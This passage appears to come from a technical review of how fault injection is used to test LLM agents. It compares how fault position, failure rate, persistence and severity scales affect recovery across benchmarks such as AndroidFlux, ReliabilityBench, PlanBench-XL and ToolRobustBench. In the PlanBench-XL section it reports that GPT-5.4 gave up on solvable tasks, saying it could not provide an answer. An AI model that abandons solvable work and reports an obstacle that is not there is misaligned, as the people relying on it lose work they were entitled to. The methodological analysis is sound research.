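These results provide little evidence about late faults, because the differences between early and late positions come mostly from other people's edits and new requirements. The changes most like faults are those to tools and sessions, where an earlier call stops being valid. Every system scored zero on these at every position, and 16 of the 17 systems scored zero on changes to running processes and resources.

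### An error in the last step of a calculation

A more direct test puts a wrong value into otherwise correct work. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) took correct written solutions to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and altered a number in one step or replaced an operator with its inverse. They then asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to continue from that step. The model used no tools, and nothing it wrote had outside effects.

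| Steps in the solution | Altered step | Type of error | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Number | 14.64 points |
| 4 | 3 | Number | 29.56 points |
| 4 | 4 | Number | 51.69 points |
| 2 | 2 | Operator | 43.97 points |
| 3 | 2 | Operator | 17.91 points |
| 3 | 3 | Operator | 56.78 points |

An error in the last step did by far the most harm. In one of the paper's examples, a baker makes 120 cookies, sells a quarter of them and bakes 30 more. If an early step gives 120 divided by 4 as 25, the model recalculates and gets 30, but if the last step gives 90 plus 30 as 115, the model reports 115.

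The researchers think that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning as it goes along. Their results suggest a simpler explanation, that the harm depends on how much work remains after the error. Swapping an operator in step 2 lowered performance by 43.97 points in two-step solutions, which left no later step in which to notice the mistake, and by 17.91 points in three-step solutions. The two sets of problems also differ in other ways, so this is not a clean comparison.

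The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the appendix, the loss from altered numbers barely changes with position, from 59.92 points at step 2 to 60.47 at step 3 and 61.70 at step 4. The two sets of figures may combine problems of different lengths, but they support very different conclusions. For swapped operators, the appendix compares the last step of a two-step solution with the last step of a four-step one, so it does not compare early errors with late ones. The finding that late errors do more harm therefore depends on the six rows above.

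### Mistakes in phone tasks

*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for phone tasks, based on agents' own mistakes rather than injected faults. The researchers collected recorded runs from 21 models on an emulated Android phone and used a language model to find the first recoverable error in each, which gave 312 cases. When they checked this method against human labels, about nine in ten of the steps it flagged were correctly identified.

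The researchers then replayed the recorded actions to bring the phone into the same state and let another agent take over. The new agent saw the earlier steps as its own and was not told that anything had gone wrong. By changing where it started, the researchers compared two remedies across 18 agents, going back and supplying an action. To go back, they started the agent just before the error instead of just after it. To supply an action, they left the error in place and added one more step, taken either from a run that later recovered or from one that failed.

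| Steps before the error | Cases | Gain from going back | Gain from a good next action over a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 116 | +8.76 points | −1.01 points |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | +7.67 points | +7.55 points |
| 7 or more | 96 | +3.41 points | +5.86 points |

Going back helped most after early errors. A good next action helped most in the middle group, and for late errors it helped more than going back did. The gain from a good next action was measured against an action from a failed run, not against no help, and only in the 196 of 312 cases where both kinds of action were available.

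The going-back column can also be read as a measure of how much the error hurt performance, since it compares the same task with and without the mistake. By this measure, an early mistake lowered performance by 8.76 points and a late one by 3.41, the reverse of the arithmetic result.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence about the remedies. Lim and colleagues calculated that the advantage of supplying an action over going back grew by 12.22 points from early to late errors, with an interval from 4.1 to 20.8, and that it grew for 17 of the 18 agents. That interval applies to the growth in the advantage, not to the fall from 8.76 to 3.41 alone. The early and late errors also come from different tasks, because a first error after seven steps requires a task that lasts that long and an agent that made no error in the first seven. Among recordings of at least 17 steps, the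 advantage grew by only 3.29 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 18.0.

A late error also leaves fewer steps, because the new agent gets only what remains of the original limit. Going back to before the error restores at most one step. If the limit is too tight for the agent to succeed from either starting point, the gap in success rates narrows, and a late error appears to do little harm because the agent would probably have failed anyway.

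### When the wrong value spreads

Suppose an order lookup returns $70 instead of $50. If this happens early, the agent may refund $70, write $70 in the email and record $70 in the accounts. If it happens just before the accounts entry, only the entry is wrong. Counting the steps that use the bad value makes early faults look worse than late ones.

But each of those steps also gives the agent a chance to notice the error. The payment tool might reject a refund larger than the order, or the agent might reread the customer's message while writing the email. In arithmetic, the model can redo a calculation in one line, so later steps mostly help. On a phone, an agent that has opened the wrong screen may take several more wrong steps before it sees the problem. This difference may be why the two studies disagree, although neither varied the number of later steps that used the wrong value.

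Missing information works in the opposite direction. The agent starts out wrong and stays wrong until the message arrives, so a late message means that more of the work rests on a false assumption. Gulati and colleagues express this as a bound. Let $C(t)$ be the share of the actions taken up to time $t$ that depended on the missing information, and $V(t)$ the benefit of supplying it then. Since the agent cannot take those actions back,

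$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr).$$

If eight of the first ten actions depended on the goal, at most a fifth of the benefit of supplying it is left. The tests used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and counted a task as successful if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tool-use tasks, agents without the goal had a 40% success rate. Supplying the goal 10% of the way through a typical run raised this to 78%, while supplying it at the 30% point raised it to only 50%. From 70% onwards, supplying it made no difference. Information about the data source lost its value more slowly. Success fell from 46% when agents received it at the earliest position to 25% at the latest, compared with 33% for agents that never received it.

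According to the abstract, any clarification after the midpoint of a run leaves agents worse off than none, but the coding results contradict this. In coding tasks with the goal withheld, agents that learned it 90% of the way through a typical run succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. In a third set of tasks, set in a simulated company, agents succeeded in only 20% of the tasks used to test a missing goal even when they had full instructions, and when they learned the goal made no visible difference.

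*DYNAREV* tests a case where most of the earlier work stays valid. For each of 30 tasks, it gave agents the same requirements either all at the start or in stages, and the later requests only added conditions. The staged version scored higher in 32% of the pairs, lower in 28% and the same in 40%. This fits the bound, because an added condition such as nonstop flights does not make the earlier search for flights useless.

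A curve showing that late information is worse is not evidence that late faults are worse, because the false assumption in Gulati's experiment lasts from the start of the run to the injection point, while a falsified tool response affects the run from the injection point to the end.

### Long conversations and actions already taken

Lim and colleagues suggest that late errors are hard to repair because they follow a long history, so the agent needs the right action more than another chance to think. They did not test this explanation by shortening the history.

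In five of their systems, Huang and colleagues first told the agent that something had changed, then let it read the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Removing the conversation brought the largest additional gain in four of the five, including 5.50 points for MiniMax-M2.7. That gain could come from shortening the context or from removing outdated facts. In a similar test in *DYNAREV*, clearing the history barely changed the average score of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 0.648 compared with 0.647. A long context may make late faults harder to recover from, but the evidence is mixed. A good test would be to add harmless text before an early fault.

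Later positions also tend to come after more irreversible actions. In one *SWE-Shift* case, a cancellation arrives after the agent has caused an external effect. GPT-5.6 Sol reversed the effect but failed the check on preserving the workspace. If the cancellation had come before the effect, there would have been nothing to reverse. The arithmetic experiment has no irreversible actions, and *AndroidFlux* includes only errors that an agent can still repair, so neither measures how such actions affect recovery. To measure this, an experimenter should place faults both before and after the action, as *UndoBench* does.

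### A score that counts early failures more

The measure of recovery can produce a difference between early and late faults even when the agent behaves identically. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, measure what they call expected recovery regret, the extra loss an agent incurs compared with the best recovery policy. The loss of a run is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \ell_t\right], \qquad \gamma = 0.9,$$

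where $H$ is the last step and $\ell_t$ is 1 if step $t$ ends in an unresolved failure, plus a smaller amount for the tokens used. The factor $\gamma^t$ shrinks with every step. At step 5 it is 0.59, and at step 20 it is 0.12. The same failure therefore adds almost five times as much loss at step 5. An experimenter who moved a fault from step 5 to step 20 would see regret fall even if the agent did nothing differently.

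The best possible policy is unknown, so in practice the researchers compare each agent with the best of the policies they tested. They also propose a formula that predicts regret from two simpler quantities, the success rate $R$ and the token cost $C$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{predicted regret} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(1 - \frac{R}{1 + 0.5\,C}\right).$$

The formula's predictions reportedly came within 5% of the observed values for four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The formula has no term for position, so it predicts the same regret for two agents with the same success rate and cost, even if one fails at step 5 and the other at step 20. It also assumes that the pattern of disturbances stays the same throughout the run. That may be reasonable when faults strike at random, but it makes the formula unsuitable for comparing early faults with late ones. The plain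 success rate is better for that purpose because it gives no extra weight to early steps.

### Steps left for the repair

The step limit can make late faults look harder to repair than early ones. Suppose the limit is 25 steps and repairing a fault takes six extra steps wherever it occurs. A fault at step 20 leaves only five steps, so no agent can recover. If the fault comes at step 5 instead, 20 steps remain, enough for the repair and 14 steps of ordinary work. An experiment with both positions would find some recoveries at step 5 and none at step 20.

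The late fault was no harder to repair than the early one. The repair adds six steps wherever the fault comes, so a task that takes $n$ steps in a clean run now takes $n + 6$, and the agent can finish within the 25-step limit only if $n$ is 19 or less. A fault at step 20 can only strike a task that lasts at least 20 steps, which then needs at least 26. That task would also have run out of steps if the fault had come at step 5, so position makes no difference here for any single task. With a limit of 40 steps, an agent could complete a 20-step task after either fault.

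Position does matter when a later fault takes more steps to repair. If the only remedy for a 20-step task is to start again, a fault at step 5 wastes five steps and the whole task takes 25, just within the limit. A fault at step 20 wastes 20, and the task takes 40. *DYNAREV* gives a rough idea of how restarting affects agents. Resetting the browser after each new request lengthened the average run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 50.3 to 59.7 steps, under a limit of 100, and lowered its score from 0.647 to 0.586. Some agents spent the rest of their steps repeating lost work.

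Experimenters can remove the effect of the limit by giving every run the same allowance after the fault, as *SWE-Shift* does with tokens. They should also check that the allowance is large enough. When Huang and colleagues varied theirs in five systems, each doubling up to four million tokens raised paired success by 0.79 to 2.67 points. Raising it from four million to 16 million added at most 0.28 points. Their standard allowance of one million was therefore somewhat tight, but it was equally tight at every position.

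However, giving the agent a fresh allowance of steps after the fault measures something different from keeping a fixed total. A company that cuts its agents off after 25 steps wants to know how often a fault at step 20 makes the task fail, including when the agent runs out of steps. An experiment can report both figures.

### Runs that end before a late fault

A fault at step 20 can only affect runs that last that long, which are those with longer tasks, slower agents or agents that are already struggling. In *DYNAREV*, GPT-6.1 Sol took 24.9 steps on average and Qwen3.8-Flash took 50.9. A fault at step 30 would miss many of Sol's runs, and those it reached would tend to be the longest.

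Suppose an agent completes 70 tasks in clean runs. Fifty are short and take about 10 steps, and 20 are long and take more than 20 steps. After a fault, the agent recovers on 40 of the short tasks and 10 of the long ones, regardless of where the fault occurs. The conditional recovery rate can still change with position, depending on which runs the experimenter counts.

| Runs counted | Fault at step 5 | Fault at step 20 |
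|---|---|---|
| Only runs that met the fault | 50 of 70 (71%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All scheduled runs | 50 of 70 (71%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Only the long tasks | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Fault position had no effect, but only the comparison on the long tasks shows this. Late faults look worse when only the runs that reached the fault are counted, because the easy tasks have dropped out. Counting all scheduled runs instead makes late faults look milder, because the 50 short tasks end safely before step 20 and count as recoveries.

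*AndroidFlux* had the same difficulty at the start of the run. The researchers wanted to start some agents three or five steps before the error, but only 39 of the 65 cases used for this had three earlier steps, and only 21 had five. They started the rest from the beginning of the task. This kept the set of cases the same, but the average then combined runs that started the intended number of steps before the error with runs that started at the beginning.

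The experimenter can compare early and late faults using a single clean run of each task. The software saves the agent's state at steps 5 and 20, then restarts from each saved state with the fault in place and the same number of steps to finish. The experimenter excludes runs that end before step 20 from both groups, so the early and late faults are tested on the same runs. The result applies only to tasks that last 20 steps or more, and the experimenter should report how many tasks that is.

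## Severity as the rate or number of failures

A common way to set the severity of a fault is to choose how often tool calls fail. At a failure rate of 10%, an agent that makes ten calls encounters one failure on average, and at 30% it encounters three. The rate is easy to set and report, but changing it also changes where the faults fall and whether a retry works.

### Twenty tasks at one failure rate

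In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta sets severity with a number λ, roughly the probability that any one tool call fails. The benchmark defines four levels.

| Level | λ | Configured failure rate | Types of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0% | None |
| Light | 0.1 | 7.5% | Timeouts, slow responses, empty responses |
| Medium | 0.2 | 17.5% | Timeouts, temporary rate limits, partial responses, changed data formats, out-of-date data |
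| Heavy | 0.3 | 27.5% | Timeouts, dropped connections, lasting rate limits, partial responses, changed data formats, cascading failures |

The types of fault change along with the fault rate. The heavy level includes a lasting rate limit that represents a suspended account, which no retry can clear. A lower score at that level could therefore come from more faults or from worse ones. Gupta ran only the baseline and the medium level, so the results provide one comparison and don't show how scores change across the severity levels.

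The tests used two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. There were 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each agent attempted every task in three wordings, twice per wording. Another 320 runs tested single types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280 runs.

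Faults lowered success by 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion. Each design had 120 runs per model at each fault level, so a gap of 2.5 points is about three runs. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta attributes ReAct's higher recovery rate to its simpler retry logic, but the difference could be due to chance. Even if every fault counts as an independent test, the 95% interval for the difference in recovery rates is about −3 to 31 points.

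These totals also seem to cover only the faults that returned an error message. The tasks averaged about 4.2 calls, so 120 runs at a 17.5% failure rate should produce about 89 faults. Half of the medium level's faults are timeouts and rate limits, or about 44, close to the reported 47 and 52. The other half mostly alter the tool's response. They can still make a task fail, but the recovery rate leaves them out.

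The evidence comparing fault types is just as weak. Agents completed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts only, 78 with partial responses only, 75 with rate limits only and 77 with a mixture. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm and suggests that variety may help agents adapt, but both ideas depend on a difference of two runs between rate limits and the mixture.

### What a per-call rate changes

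Suppose each call fails independently with probability λ. A run of $n$ calls then has $\lambda n$ faults on average, and the probability of at least one is

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n.$$

The first fault falls on call $k$ with probability $(1-\lambda)^{k-1}\lambda$. Among runs that meet a fault, the average position of the first one is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} - \frac{n(1-\lambda)^n}{1-(1-\lambda)^n}.$$

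| Calls | λ | At least one fault | Expected faults | Average position of the first fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 41% | 0.5 | Call 2.8 (56% of the run) |
| 5 | 0.2 | 67% | 1 | Call 2.6 (51%) |
| 5 | 0.4 | 92% | 2 | Call 2.1 (42%) |
| 20 | 0.1 | 88% | 2 | Call 7.2 (36%) |
| 20 | 0.2 | 99% | 4 | Call 4.8 (24%) |
| 20 | 0.4 | Over 99.9% | 8 | Call 2.5 (12%) |

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 in a 20-call run doubles the average number of faults and moves the first one from about the fifth call to the second or third, but hardly changes the chance that the agent meets at least one. If success falls, the experimenter can't tell whether more faults or earlier faults caused it. Such runs also can't show whether late faults are worse than early ones, because most long runs contain both. For example, at λ = 0.2, the last fault in a 20-call run falls on average around call 16.

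The rate also determines whether a retry works, because the retry can fail too. Consider an agent that gives up once the same call has failed three times. It gets stuck on any given step with probability $\lambda^3$, so it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

$$(1-\lambda^3)^n.$$

If each call fails independently with probability λ, an agent that tries each step up to three times finishes a 20-step task with probability $(1-\lambda^3)^{20}$. This is 85% at λ = 0.2 and 27% at λ = 0.4, even though the agent follows the same policy at both rates, because its retries fail more often at the higher rate. Retries also use up calls. An agent that never gives up needs $1/(1-\lambda)$ calls per step on average, so 20 steps take 25 calls at λ = 0.2 and about 33 at λ = 0.4. Under a limit of 30 calls, the higher rate would usually leave the task unfinished however well the agent handled each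 fault.

An experimenter can separate these effects by fixing a schedule instead of a rate. The schedule sets how many faults occur, at which steps, and how many times each affected call fails before it works. They can then change one and hold the others constant.

### Rates up to 0.5 on short tasks

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* covers a wider range, from λ = 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. In its main experiment, five fixed programs attempt 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools and no language model. Each program runs every task with three seeds at each rate, for a total of 9,000 runs. The static program stops at the first fault. The self-healing program classifies each error and selects a remedy, such as a retry, a substitute tool or a new search.

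| Program | Success, λ from 0 to 0.3 | Success, λ of 0.4 and 0.5 | Recovered, among runs with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 80.4% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Retry only | 98.4% | 86.7% | 81% |
| ReAct-style loop | 98.3% | 85.7% | 79% |
| Replan from the start | 98.2% | 85.2% | 77% |
| Self-healing | 99.6% | 97.3% | 96% |

Self-healing beats plain retry by 1.2 points at low failure rates and by 10.6 points at high rates. An experimenter who only tested rates up to 0.3 would have found almost no difference between the four programs that attempt recovery.

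Even a rate of 0.5 causes few faults in these tasks because they are short. The static program completes a task only if no fault occurs, so we can use its score to estimate the number of steps at which a fault could occur. Averaged over rates of 0.4 and 0.5, it would complete 55% of tasks with one such step, 31% with two and 5% with five. It completed 49.3%, so a typical task had between one and two. A rate of 0.5 therefore caused between half a fault and one fault per first attempt. Gupta's medium level has a much lower rate, 17.5%, but applies it to 4.2 calls per run and so causes a similar number of faults, about 0.7.

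The paper describes its fault schedules as matched across the five programs, but it also lists the program among the inputs to the random seed, which would give each program different faults at the same rate. The results suggest that this happened. Subtracting the recovered runs from the successful ones gives the runs that succeeded without encountering a fault. Their share of all runs would be the same for every program under identical schedules, but it ranges from 70.1% for the static program to 72.8% for replanning. In a separate experiment on variants of the self-healing program alone, it is 67.0% for every variant. The mismatch is too small to explain the gap at high fault rates, and the last column of the table, calculated from the published totals, adjusts for it.

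Each recovery attempt also gets a new random draw of faults. Judging from the static program, a first attempt fails about 46% of the time at λ = 0.4. Two independent attempts would both fail about 21% of the time, leaving 79% success, which matches the retry program's 79.0% with one recovery attempt. Allowing more attempts nearly removes the differences between programs. Averaged over rates of 0.2 and 0.4, self-healing succeeded 94.0% of the time and plain retry 85.3% with one recovery attempt, compared with 100% and 99.2% with five. How severe a given failure rate is therefore depends heavily on the number of retries the agent may make.

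The same researchers designed both the faults and the self-healing program's remedies, so the remedies matched the faults well and the program's 96% figure is probably optimistic. In a small test with a live model on 15 tasks, all three programs completed every run. The study is better evidence about failure rates and retry limits than about how language models recover.

### Failures that last

A broken server tends to stay broken, so the convenient assumption that failures are independent may not hold. Suppose 20% of calls fail on average in each of two experiments on a five-step task. In one experiment each call fails independently, and in the other every tool is down for the whole run in one run out of five.

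| Agent | Independent failures | Whole-run failures |
|---|---|---|
| Never retries | 33% | 80% |
| Tries each call up to three times | 96% | 80% |

Both experiments have the same average failure rate, but independent failures are worse for the first agent and better for the second. The experimenter therefore has to state how common failures are and how long they last.

Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on reported problems with MCP tools. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public code repositories and used GPT-4o to classify each by type of failure and persistence. The profile has 18 combinations of type and persistence, each weighted by how often it appeared. By weight, 91.3% are permanent, 8.0% are intermittent and under 1% are transient. People are more likely to report a failure that persists, so they treat the profile as a stress test and not as an estimate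 of how often tools fail.

The injector draws one combination at the first tool call. A permanent fault affects every later call to every tool, so most runs had a fault on every call. Of the 1,905 faults that fired, nine were transient or intermittent. An intermittent fault stayed active for about four calls on average but was expected to fire at most 0.42 times, and half of the runs made no more than two calls. The study therefore provides very little evidence about brief failures.

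The number of faults that fire in a run is a poor measure of severity because it depends partly on what the agent does. The fault schedule is a better measure because the experimenter sets it before the run. In this experiment, runs with more faults did not score lower. Among completed runs with at least one fault, each additional fault was associated with a change of +0.06 points out of 10 (interval −0.004 to 0.12). The first fault had usually already lowered the score, and agents that kept calling tools met more faults while still producing partial answers. One agent design averaged 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 and 1.8 for the other two, mostly because it made more calls. Runs with permanently wrong outputs averaged 7.5 faults, compared with 4.2 for runs with permanent error messages, which more often lead an agent to stop.

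A permanent error on every tool also leaves the agent no way to get the data a task requires. The 60% loss in this study therefore depends on both how well agents recover and how well they answer from memory. In one run, gpt-oss-120B listed upcoming AI conferences from memory after its tool calls failed, and scored 9.4 out of 10.

### One pop-up or many

Another way to raise severity is to repeat the same fault. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) covers a web page with a pop-up that the agent must dismiss before it can click anything else. The injector can make the pop-up appear once and not return after the agent dismisses it, appear on every page load, or appear with a fixed probability on each page load.

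The comparison of schedules used Magento, software for running online shops, and GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model. Both agents in the table, ASI and MPCR, had the same library of procedures learned from earlier runs. ASI is the standard agent, while MPCR also checks which actions the current page allows. Each agent ran on the version of Magento where it had learned the procedures and on a newer version.

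| Pop-up schedule | ASI, original version | MPCR, original version | ASI, newer version | MPCR, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 16.96% | 30.70% | 16.67% | 18.42% |
| Every page load | 17.95% | 20.35% | 7.86% | 8.77% |
| Random | 26.95% | 30.97% | 18.18% | 20.18% |

Chen and colleagues describe the repeated pop-up as the hardest schedule throughout, but it made no real difference for ASI on the original version. A likely reason is that ASI often failed to get past the first pop-up. They examined 29 Magento tasks that ASI solved without a pop-up but failed with a single one, and in 26 of them it used up all its steps. Repeating a fault makes the test harder only for agents that can recover from it once, because an agent stuck at the first pop-up never reaches the later ones.

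The main results use the single pop-up, which Chen and colleagues call a lower bound on the harm. But the random schedule did less harm in all four columns, because some runs had no pop-up.

The repeated schedule may also make some tasks impossible. The researchers checked by hand that each of their main conditions has a solution, but those conditions use the single pop-up. If dismissing a pop-up takes one step, a task that loads five pages needs five extra steps instead of one, and the step limit may not allow that.

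### Closing off routes to the answer

Retrying eventually works when calls fail independently, and dismissing the pop-up clears the page at least for a while. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of recovery by blocking tools for the whole run, so the agent has to find another way to finish. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent cannot see the full list of tools, so it searches for them by describing the information it has or needs. The shortest solution to each task uses at least five different tools.

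Before each run, the software chooses which tools to block and leaves at least one complete route to the answer. If a search would have returned a blocked tool, the agent gets a replacement that doesn't do the job. Severity is the share of valid routes that the blocks close: 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, or all but one. The same severity can require different numbers of blocked tools, because blocking one tool closes every route that uses it. For example, closing 60% of routes might take one blocked tool in one task and four in another.

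In results from June 2026, GPT-5.4 completed 51.90% of tasks with no routes blocked and about 30% with one route left open. The other three models tested with varying numbers of open routes also did worse as more routes were blocked. When the one open route was the longest, GPT-5.4 completed 11.36% of tasks. Only one route was open in both the 30% and 11.36% results, so counting open routes leaves out much of what makes a block severe.

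The longest route takes more turns, but the 100-turn limit probably wasn't the main obstacle, since GPT-5.4 averaged 23 turns without blocks. It tended to give up instead. In 80.6% of its failures under blocking, it said it could not provide the answer, although it had been told that every task was solvable. But giving up early is only part of the problem, since most models gained less than 5 points when Liu and colleagues told agents to continue after a wrong answer, up to five times. Before most unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agents had already found a tool that would have helped but did not use it.

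The advantage of this design over a per-call rate is that every model faces the same blocked tools, no matter how many calls it makes. But an agent that happens to start on the open route may never search for a blocked tool, so the scores reflect both recovery and luck in choosing a route.

Another comparison kept the same tools blocked and changed only what replaced them. The replacements returned an error message, returned a useless value without an error (such as "tuna" as the status of a refund), or did a related but different job (such as looking up the order's status instead of the refund's). With one route left, the silent wrong value produced the lowest accuracy in every model tested. The benchmark rejects any call that uses a value from an unreliable tool, and it rejected 12.0% of calls in this condition, compared with 9.7% for error messages and 9.9% for related tools. Accuracy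 therefore depended on the type of fault even when the number of blocked tools was the same, so a severity scale based on counts needs to keep the type of fault constant, which the levels in *ReliabilityBench* do not do.

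## A light, medium and heavy severity scale

*ToolRobustBench*, a benchmark published in August 2026, varies the severity of a fault while keeping its type the same. It applies light, medium and heavy versions of each of its 14 fault subtypes to the same 48 tasks. The researchers tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

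Each task needs one tool call. In one task, a user asks how to get from a hotel to an expo by metro, not just how long it takes. The model has to pick the route tool instead of the similar travel-time tool, fill in the origin, destination and mode of travel, and report the result (9 km and 22 minutes). The benchmark has 40 tools with fixed outputs, and the main study used a sample of 16.

| Family | What changes | Subtypes |
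|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Names and descriptions of the tools | Changed name, vaguer description, confusingly similar tools |
| User request | Wording of the task | Indirect wording, missing details, distraction, conflicting constraints |
| Tool output | Data the tool returns | Altered structure, missing evidence, wrong values, competing evidence |
| Runtime | Status and error messages | Unavailable service, inconsistent attempts, poor error messages |

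Changed tool descriptions and requests are in place before the run begins, so only the tool-output and runtime families disturb a run that is already under way. Each model also attempted the 48 tasks without a fault once per family, which gives a total of

$$7 \times [(4 \times 48) + (14 \times 3 \times 48)] = 15{,}456 \text{ records}.$$

### Scoring severity before any model runs

The researchers built each version from small operations, such as dropping a field or adding a misleading note. They gave every operation a strength score for how much it degrades the information. For three of the four families, the severity of a version $v$ is the sum of the scores of its operations:

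$$S(v) = \sum_{o \in v} s(o).$$

For the tool interface, they combine this sum with measurements of the text, such as how much a tool's name has changed and how many words of its description survive. Before any model runs, the software checks that every subtype satisfies

$$0 < S_{\text{light}} < S_{\text{medium}} < S_{\text{heavy}}$$

and that no version strays into another subtype. If a check fails, the software stops with an error and produces no test records.

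A light version of a fault uses one weak operation. A medium version uses a stronger one, or adds an amplifier (an extra operation that increases the effect) to the light version. A heavy version uses the strongest operation available, often by adding more amplifiers to the medium version. All the operations belong to one subtype, and the researchers test pairs of subtypes in a separate experiment.

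The changed tool name is the simplest subtype to follow. The appendix lists three kinds of replacement name, and the table ranks them by strength in the order listed, which is an assumption. The example names are made up.

| Level | General rule | Replacement name | Example for `get_weather` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | One weak or surface change | Readable alias | `weather_lookup` |
| Medium | More ambiguity | Partly opaque identifier | `wx_fetch` |
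| Heavy | Strongest change in the subtype | Name that looks like an internal code | `svc_0417` |

The tool works the same under each name, and a model can still identify it from its description. Models succeeded on 93.0% of these cases across the three levels.

Others can reproduce a score like this, and it doesn't change when a new model comes out. But the researchers chose the scores, so the check confirms only that the levels follow the researchers' own ranking, and it would still pass if they had overrated an operation.

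Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, also measures the size of the change actually made. A language model rewrites school arithmetic problems at a requested level, and for most types of change, software then calculates how much of the text differs from the original. A problem requested at level 3 that comes out at level 2 counts as level 2. This catches rewrites that miss the requested level, but it measures only the input, so it can't show how hard the problem is for a model.

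### Results by level

Average success fell from 97.9% without a fault to 86.9% at the light level, 72.4% at medium and 49.1% at heavy. Every level uses the same 48 tasks, so harder tasks cannot explain the fall. Since nearly all runs without a fault succeeded, the conditional recovery rate would be almost the same as the success rate. At the heavy level it would be between about 48% and 50%, whichever tasks failed without a fault.

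The average hides large differences between the families. Each rate below is the average of the seven models' published rates.

| Family | Clean | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 99.4% | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| User request | 98.8% | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| Tool output | 95.5% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% |
| Runtime | 97.9% | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% |

Even light faults in the tool output lowered performance by 33 points. Runtime faults did little harm at the light level and most of their harm at the medium level, while changes to the request did most of their harm at the heavy level. Light faults in the tool output were also much harder for agents than heavy changes to the interface. "Heavy" therefore only means "heavier than the medium version of the same subtype", so a paper that reports results for "heavy faults" needs to name the subtypes.

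The clean baseline also varies. On the same 48 tasks without faults, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed at least 97.9% in three of the families but 75.0% in the tool-output family. Light output faults reduced its completion rate from 75.0% to 40.6%, a smaller drop than its other baselines would suggest.

### When a heavier fault is easier

Although the severity score always rises from one level to the next, success does not always fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 43.1% of medium runtime faults correctly and 55.6% of heavy ones. For these faults, the model reads the tool's messages and has to state whether the call succeeded, whether to retry it, the kind of failure and the final result. The researchers explain that an explicit failure at the heavy level can be easier to classify than a mixture of stale data and partial results. A message that the service is unavailable answers most of these questions,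 whereas the model has to judge how much of a partial response is reliable.

Adding up strength scores doesn't account for how noticeable the damage is, and an operation that does more damage can also make it more obvious. Kraishan found that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%.

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, had a similar reversal for a different reason. Its slight level introduced typing errors into the names of tools and their parameters, its medium level reversed those names or replaced them with random strings, and its heavy level swapped names between tools or added new required parameters. GPT-4 chose the right tool more often at the medium level (84.29%) than at the slight (77.14%) or heavy (60.00%) levels. People scored 88.57% at the slight and medium levels and 85.71% at the heavy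 level.

GPT-4 did worse at the slight level than at the medium level because it corrected typing errors in tool names. Given a tool called `predOict_aTge`, a GPT model would call `predict_age`, which did not exist, but it copied random strings unchanged. Ye and colleagues attribute 29.17% of GPT-4's tool-selection errors at the slight level to these corrections. That is 14 of its 48 errors in 210 cases, which accounts for nearly all of the 15-case gap between the slight and medium levels. The benchmark scored only the first call. In a longer run, the agent would probably get a tool-not-found error and could then copy the name exactly.

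On longer tasks, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranked four kinds of edit to an agent's tools by size and tested them on Hunyuan-3-High, a model from Tencent. The smallest edit, rewriting a tool's description, lowered success by 21.1 points, while the largest, removing a tool entirely, lowered it by 5.3 points. One rewritten description falsely claimed that a file-reading tool could open only certain types of file. The tool still worked and returned no error, so the agent had no indication that the description was wrong. However, the two results correspond to net losses of only four tasks out of 19 and one out of 19, and the sets of tasks differed. They give reason to doubt that larger edits do more harm, but they are not enough to establish the opposite order.

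### Estimating difficulty from results

The strength of a fault, as constructed, and its difficulty for a model are separate quantities, and difficulty has to come from test results. The obvious measure is the share of models that fail. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest form, the probability that model $j$ solves item $i$ is

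$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

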